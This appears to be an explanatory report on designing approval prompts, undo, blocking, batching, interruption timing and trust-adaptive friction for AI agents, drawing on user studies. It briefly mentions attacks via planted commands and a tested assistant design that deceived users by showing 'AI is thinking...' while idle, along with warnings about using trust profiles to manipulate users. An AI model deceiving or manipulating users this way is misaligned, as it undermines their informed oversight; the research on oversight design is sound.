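Letting the user reverse an action makes $L$ smaller. Suppose the user notices 90% of harmful actions afterwards and can reverse each in two minutes, while the rest take an hour to repair. The average loss falls from 60 minutes to about 8. A prompt on a flagged action then prevents a loss of about 45 seconds and takes about 40 seconds, before counting $k$, so the agent should probably act without asking.

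The best evidence for undo is the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, which kept agents' changes on hold and let them work with fewer interruptions. But many actions are harder to undo than they look. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can reliably reverse. In its draft ratings, 333 tools change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 are in the last class.

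An undo is exact only if there is a full record of how things were before, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. Deleting an agent's public message fails the last condition because people may have read it.

They also found problems with private files. Restoring a saved copy of a document brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had added since. An "Undo" button that did this without warning could do more damage than the agent's mistake. A more careful method kept the colleague's additions if they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping changes for a person to sort out.

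People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI system's help and agreed with only 75. Sufi rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than in the draft, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change.

Sorting actions this way doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent sessions under different rules. A simple rule that distinguished reading from making changes would have triggered 1,895 approval prompts in the 1,209 harmless sessions. Their own rule, which also depended on what the agent had read earlier, would have triggered 1,904. It would have triggered a prompt at the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for the simple rule. Saving a copy before certain file changes removed 15 prompts, only one of them in a harmless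 session.

Undo can also make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users would have less reason to monitor their agents if someone else bore the cost of reversing mistakes. For example, a bank that refunds any payment an agent makes by accident would have to pay staff to review the claims. If users check less, fewer will notice a mistake in time to reverse it, and the 90% in the earlier example will fall.

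### Batch, block or offer another way

An agent can also hold several requests and present them together, which saves time because the user switches attention only once. The evidence that grouping requests improves decisions is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, and users of Claude Code rejected plans far more often than single actions, though the plans may have needed more changes. A fair test would give the same requests to some people one at a time and to others as a list.

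Batching increases the harm a careless click can do. If the ten flagged actions in the example arrive as a list with an "Approve all" button, one click can approve every harmful action among them. Requiring a separate answer for the riskiest items would reduce this danger but save less time. Batching is also impractical when the agent needs an answer before it can take the next step.

Blocking an action takes no attention from the user. It stops every harmful action of that kind, along with every harmless one. Ignoring $c$ and $k$, a block is better than a prompt when

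$$p(1-h)L > (1-p)(1-f)B$$

With the figures for flagged actions, that happens once $p$ exceeds about 28%. A designer should usually set a higher threshold, because estimates of $p$ are rough and the user can't correct a wrong block. Blocking has worked most clearly in browsers, on sites whose owners have promised always to have a valid certificate. A company could do something similar by forbidding its agents to send customer records to outside addresses. The software would have to recognise customer records, but it wouldn't have to guess whether anyone wanted to send them.

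If a warning gives a reason and a safe alternative, a false alarm is less disruptive because the user can still get the work done. An agent could write, "This file contains 340 customers' addresses. Send the auditor only the totals?" instead of "Action blocked". Two experiments give parts of this design some support. More people left the page when Chrome's certificate warning made leaving the obvious choice, and people approved fewer unsafe requests when the approval screen gave them more facts. Neither experiment tested a reason and an alternative together.

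### Between tasks or in the middle of one

How likely a user is to catch a mistake also depends on what they are doing when the prompt appears. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), several of whom also worked on the app-store experiment, tested this with people in a brain scanner. The participants answered permission warnings either while holding something in memory or between memory tasks. They disregarded about 14% more of the warnings while their memory was occupied, and a brain region involved in recalling facts was less active.

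The researchers then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test. They paid 856 people to watch a 30-second video, summarise it on another website and copy a confirmation code. Chrome's real message offering to remove unwanted software appeared at one of nine moments, chosen at random for each person.

| When the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
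| Waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| Switching to the second website | 46% |
| Moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| Typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| Copying the confirmation code | 87% |

Even at the worst moment between tasks, the response rate was 28 percentage points higher than at the best moment during one, a larger difference than the changing design made in the app store. But the researchers counted any click on the message as a response, including "Dismiss". People could also keep working with the message on the screen. They can't do that if an agent stops until they answer, so a busy user might approve the agent's prompt without reading it. There is some evidence that good timing helps with this too. People who responded between tasks moved the mouse to the button more slowly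 and less directly, which the researchers interpret as a sign of thought.

Two newer studies looked at when programmers want an AI assistant to interrupt them. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), professional developers used an assistant from the software company JetBrains in their everyday work. The assistant offered to improve their code at three points.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Accepted the offer | Dismissed it |
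|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One participant said the offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". Timing may not fully explain this, since someone who has just rejected one AI edit has good reason to be wary of the next. Developers did value short explanations they could understand at a glance, though one wanted none.

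*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 times when an AI programming assistant stepped in without being asked. Programmers made use of 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They responded most often after they had changed several lines, written a comment or run the program. They ignored about half of the messages that appeared when they finished a block of code, though that also seems like a natural break. Many of those messages only praised the code and asked if the programmer needed more help, so even a well-timed message needs to contain something useful.

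These were offers of help, which people can safely decline. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), reviewing work on assistants that speak up unprompted, also reports that interventions work more consistently between tasks and that too many reduce people's trust and sense of control.

An AI agent should time its interruptions to breaks in the user's work, which may be separate from its own. If someone is writing a report while the agent tidies their folders, the agent could delay a deletion and the warning about it until the user finishes a paragraph or opens another program, and carry on with safer steps in the meantime. But it should interrupt immediately to warn about a payment due in one minute.

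When a user faces a deadline, there may be no good moment to interrupt. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people in a hurry relied more on wrong AI advice if they saw it before making their own decision. That is a reason to rely more on holds and blocks, and less on the user's judgement, when the user is rushing.

### Adapting to the person

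Some users check almost everything and others almost nothing, so a prompt that helps one may only annoy another. An assistant could add friction when a user trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person made 30 decisions with advice from a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

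In some groups, people who rated their trust above 8 saw an argument against the AI's next answer. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23% and improved the accuracy of their decisions by 8 to 20%. Showing the argument every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw the argument than if they never did. A ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance on the science questions. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

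A real assistant can't ask users to rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of the session, and none could reliably identify moments when it was high or low. High trust also isn't always a problem. If the AI is right far more often than the user, adding arguments against its answers may lead the user to rely on it too little.

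An assistant could instead measure overreliance directly with a short test that includes some deliberately wrong advice. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had people play a doctor treating aliens, with a logic puzzle for each patient and a 20-minute limit. The researchers planted wrong AI advice in a few puzzles. People's responses to two of these puzzles predicted, with over 90% accuracy, whether they would be in the half that relied more on wrong advice in later puzzles. In earlier research, personality questionnaires had been poor predictors.

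In a second experiment, people who failed the test got help designed for them. For example, they didn't see the AI's recommendation when the AI was uncertain. They became more accurate than similar people who got standard help. For those who passed, the type of help made little difference. But someone who is careful with logic puzzles may be careless with emails or on a different day, so an assistant would have to repeat the test.

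### Letting software choose the friction

Designers can also use software to learn which kind of help works for whom. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) first gave 142 people randomly chosen types of AI help as they matched fictional patients with exercise programmes. The types included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help only on request. From these records, the software learned a policy for choosing what to show each person in each case, taking into account how much the person enjoyed thinking and how uncertain the AI was.

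In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for accuracy led to better decisions than the other kinds of help. Harvard's engineering school reports that in many cases people using it outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. A policy trained to help people learn the task was much less successful, beating the accuracy policy only in the first experiment and only among people who got less enjoyment from thinking. Those people also seldom asked for help when they had to request it, so an assistant that waits for them to ask may never help them.

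*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tries different kinds of support during use and learns which work for each person. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this approach assumes people will keep responding to each kind of support in the same way, when their trust changes with experience. Habituation raises the same problem, because a prompt that worked in the first week may be the wrong choice by the tenth.

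All these systems learn from whether a decision was right, but an agent often has only the user's decision to learn from. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicted which personal data people would let an agent share. Its predictions were correct 85% of the time, and 94% when it was confident. But people's choices were often poor. They agreed to share 78% of the unnecessary data they mistakenly thought the agent needed, and 38% even of the data they correctly recognised as unnecessary. A model trained on such choices can predict them accurately and still share too much data.

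Learning from dismissals can also make an assistant warn too little. Suppose 4% of its warnings are correct, as at the threshold in the worked example. A perfectly careful user then has a 44% chance of rightly dismissing 20 warnings in a row. If the assistant treats this as a sign that the user doesn't want warnings, it will stop showing them to someone who was reading every one. It will also stop collecting the evidence that could correct its mistake. Designers can reduce this risk by showing warnings about severe harm whatever the user's history, and by still showing a small random sample of the others.

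A profile of someone's trust or carelessness is also sensitive. An employer might use it to judge staff, and a shop's assistant might save its most expensive offers for when a customer trusts it most. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such profiles to manipulate people, and recommend telling users when an assistant is modelling their trust. Yet one design they tested deceived users whose trust was low by displaying "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds while the AI did nothing, and this delay didn't improve decisions.

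### How to test an interruption

Suppose a company wants to know whether prompting on ten flagged actions a day is better than prompting on all 200. It could begin by replaying old sessions, as Waghmare and Sufi did, to count how many prompts each rule would produce. But it would need a trial with real users to learn how people answer the prompts and what the agent does after a refusal, because a replay can't show either.

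A study could randomly assign users to four groups: no prompts, ten a day, fifty a day, or one for every action. An automatic check would block the most dangerous actions in every group, to protect users who get no prompts from serious harm.

The company needs a group with no prompts so that it doesn't credit the prompts with catching mistakes that users would have noticed anyway. Many employers drew the wrong conclusion about phishing lessons because they had no untrained group for comparison. Since users without prompts have nothing to refuse, the company should compare the two groups by the damage remaining at the end of each day and the work completed. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly recommend judging reliance on AI by its effects on the user. For advice about a job or a relationship, that could mean checking weeks later.

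Randomly varying the number of prompts also guards against mistaking the carelessness of fast clickers for an effect of repetition, which may have happened in Anthropic's planted-command study. With random assignment, any difference between the groups must come from the prompting rule or from chance. To estimate $k$, the company could also add different numbers of harmless prompts before the same planted request and measure how much each extra prompt lowers the catch rate.

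Seeded tests are necessary because an approval rate of 97% could come from a careful user or a careless one. The planted actions should never run, and they should be rare, because users who meet one every hour will learn to look for them. If each person sees only one, the company needs nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 60%. With only 30 people in each group, the company could easily miss a useful improvement and conclude that the prompts made no difference.

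The company should also count how often users refuse legitimate actions. Otherwise, a prompt that frightens people into refusing everything would look like a success. Such refusals are common even without frightening prompts. In Wu and colleagues' study, 91% of people at least once withheld data that the agent needed, and people refused to share passport details more than half of the time, including for tasks that required them.

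A trial of one or two days might measure only how users react to something new, so the company should run it for at least several weeks. It should also track people who leave. The JetBrains study lasted five working days, and its response rates stayed steady, but the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8. If the people who left were the ones who disliked the interruptions, the remaining users would appear to tolerate them well. The company should therefore count everyone in their original group, including those who switch the prompts off.

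Finally, the company could remove the prompts for a random half of each prompted group and see how well those users notice mistakes on their own. They should do better than people who never had prompts if they have learned what to look for, but may do worse if they have come to depend on being asked. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that this test also needs a comparison group, because people improve with practice and forget over time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show what the prompts did. They also caution that a fall in performance after removal may only reflect the absence of a useful tool, rather than a loss of skill.

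This last test may need more than one score. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study in which medical trainees practised with an AI system that had a systematic bias. When they later worked alone, they were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right, but repeated its bias on others. Users who have seen prompts only about deletions might likewise become better at spotting dangerous deletions and worse at noticing a dangerous email, so the company should plant both dangerous deletions and dangerous emails.

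### Who wants fewer interruptions?

A company may run a good trial and still choose the worse design, because users notice interruptions more than the losses those interruptions prevent. Suppose prompts save one user in 1,000 from a serious loss each week, and a company compares versions with and without them for a week, with 1,000 people in each group. Everyone in the group with prompts is interrupted, while about one person in the other group suffers the loss. The version without prompts will probably get better ratings, even if the loss is large enough to justify the prompts.

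Mitchell and colleagues see a conflict between user satisfaction and oversight, citing early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The evidence is mixed. In the meal experiment, people gave only slightly lower ratings to the designs that made them think, while groups that used the most successful AI devil's advocate gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. Preferences also vary considerably between people. Some developers in the JetBrains study wanted the assistant to review every set of changes automatically, while another found it annoying to keep dismissing the offer of a review.

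Ratings can affect the AI model as well as the prompts. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, correct or not, and the resulting models may express more certainty than they should. Users of such a model need friction more because they have less reason to check its work, but friction may seem less necessary to them.

Companies can also have reasons to interrupt too much. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an AI assistant to doctors may worry most about overreliance, because it could be liable when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis. A warning on every answer might help the company blame the doctor, even if it makes doctors less likely to read the warnings that matter, which is already a serious problem with hospital software.

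A company can protect useful friction by deciding before a trial what would count as failure. It might refuse to release any version that lets through more planted dangers than the current one, however much users like it, and set a similar limit on how often the assistant wrongly refuses legitimate actions. It could then use user satisfaction to choose among the versions that pass. Managers under pressure to increase usage may be tempted to relax those limits, so it would help if someone outside the product team chose the planted dangers and published the results.
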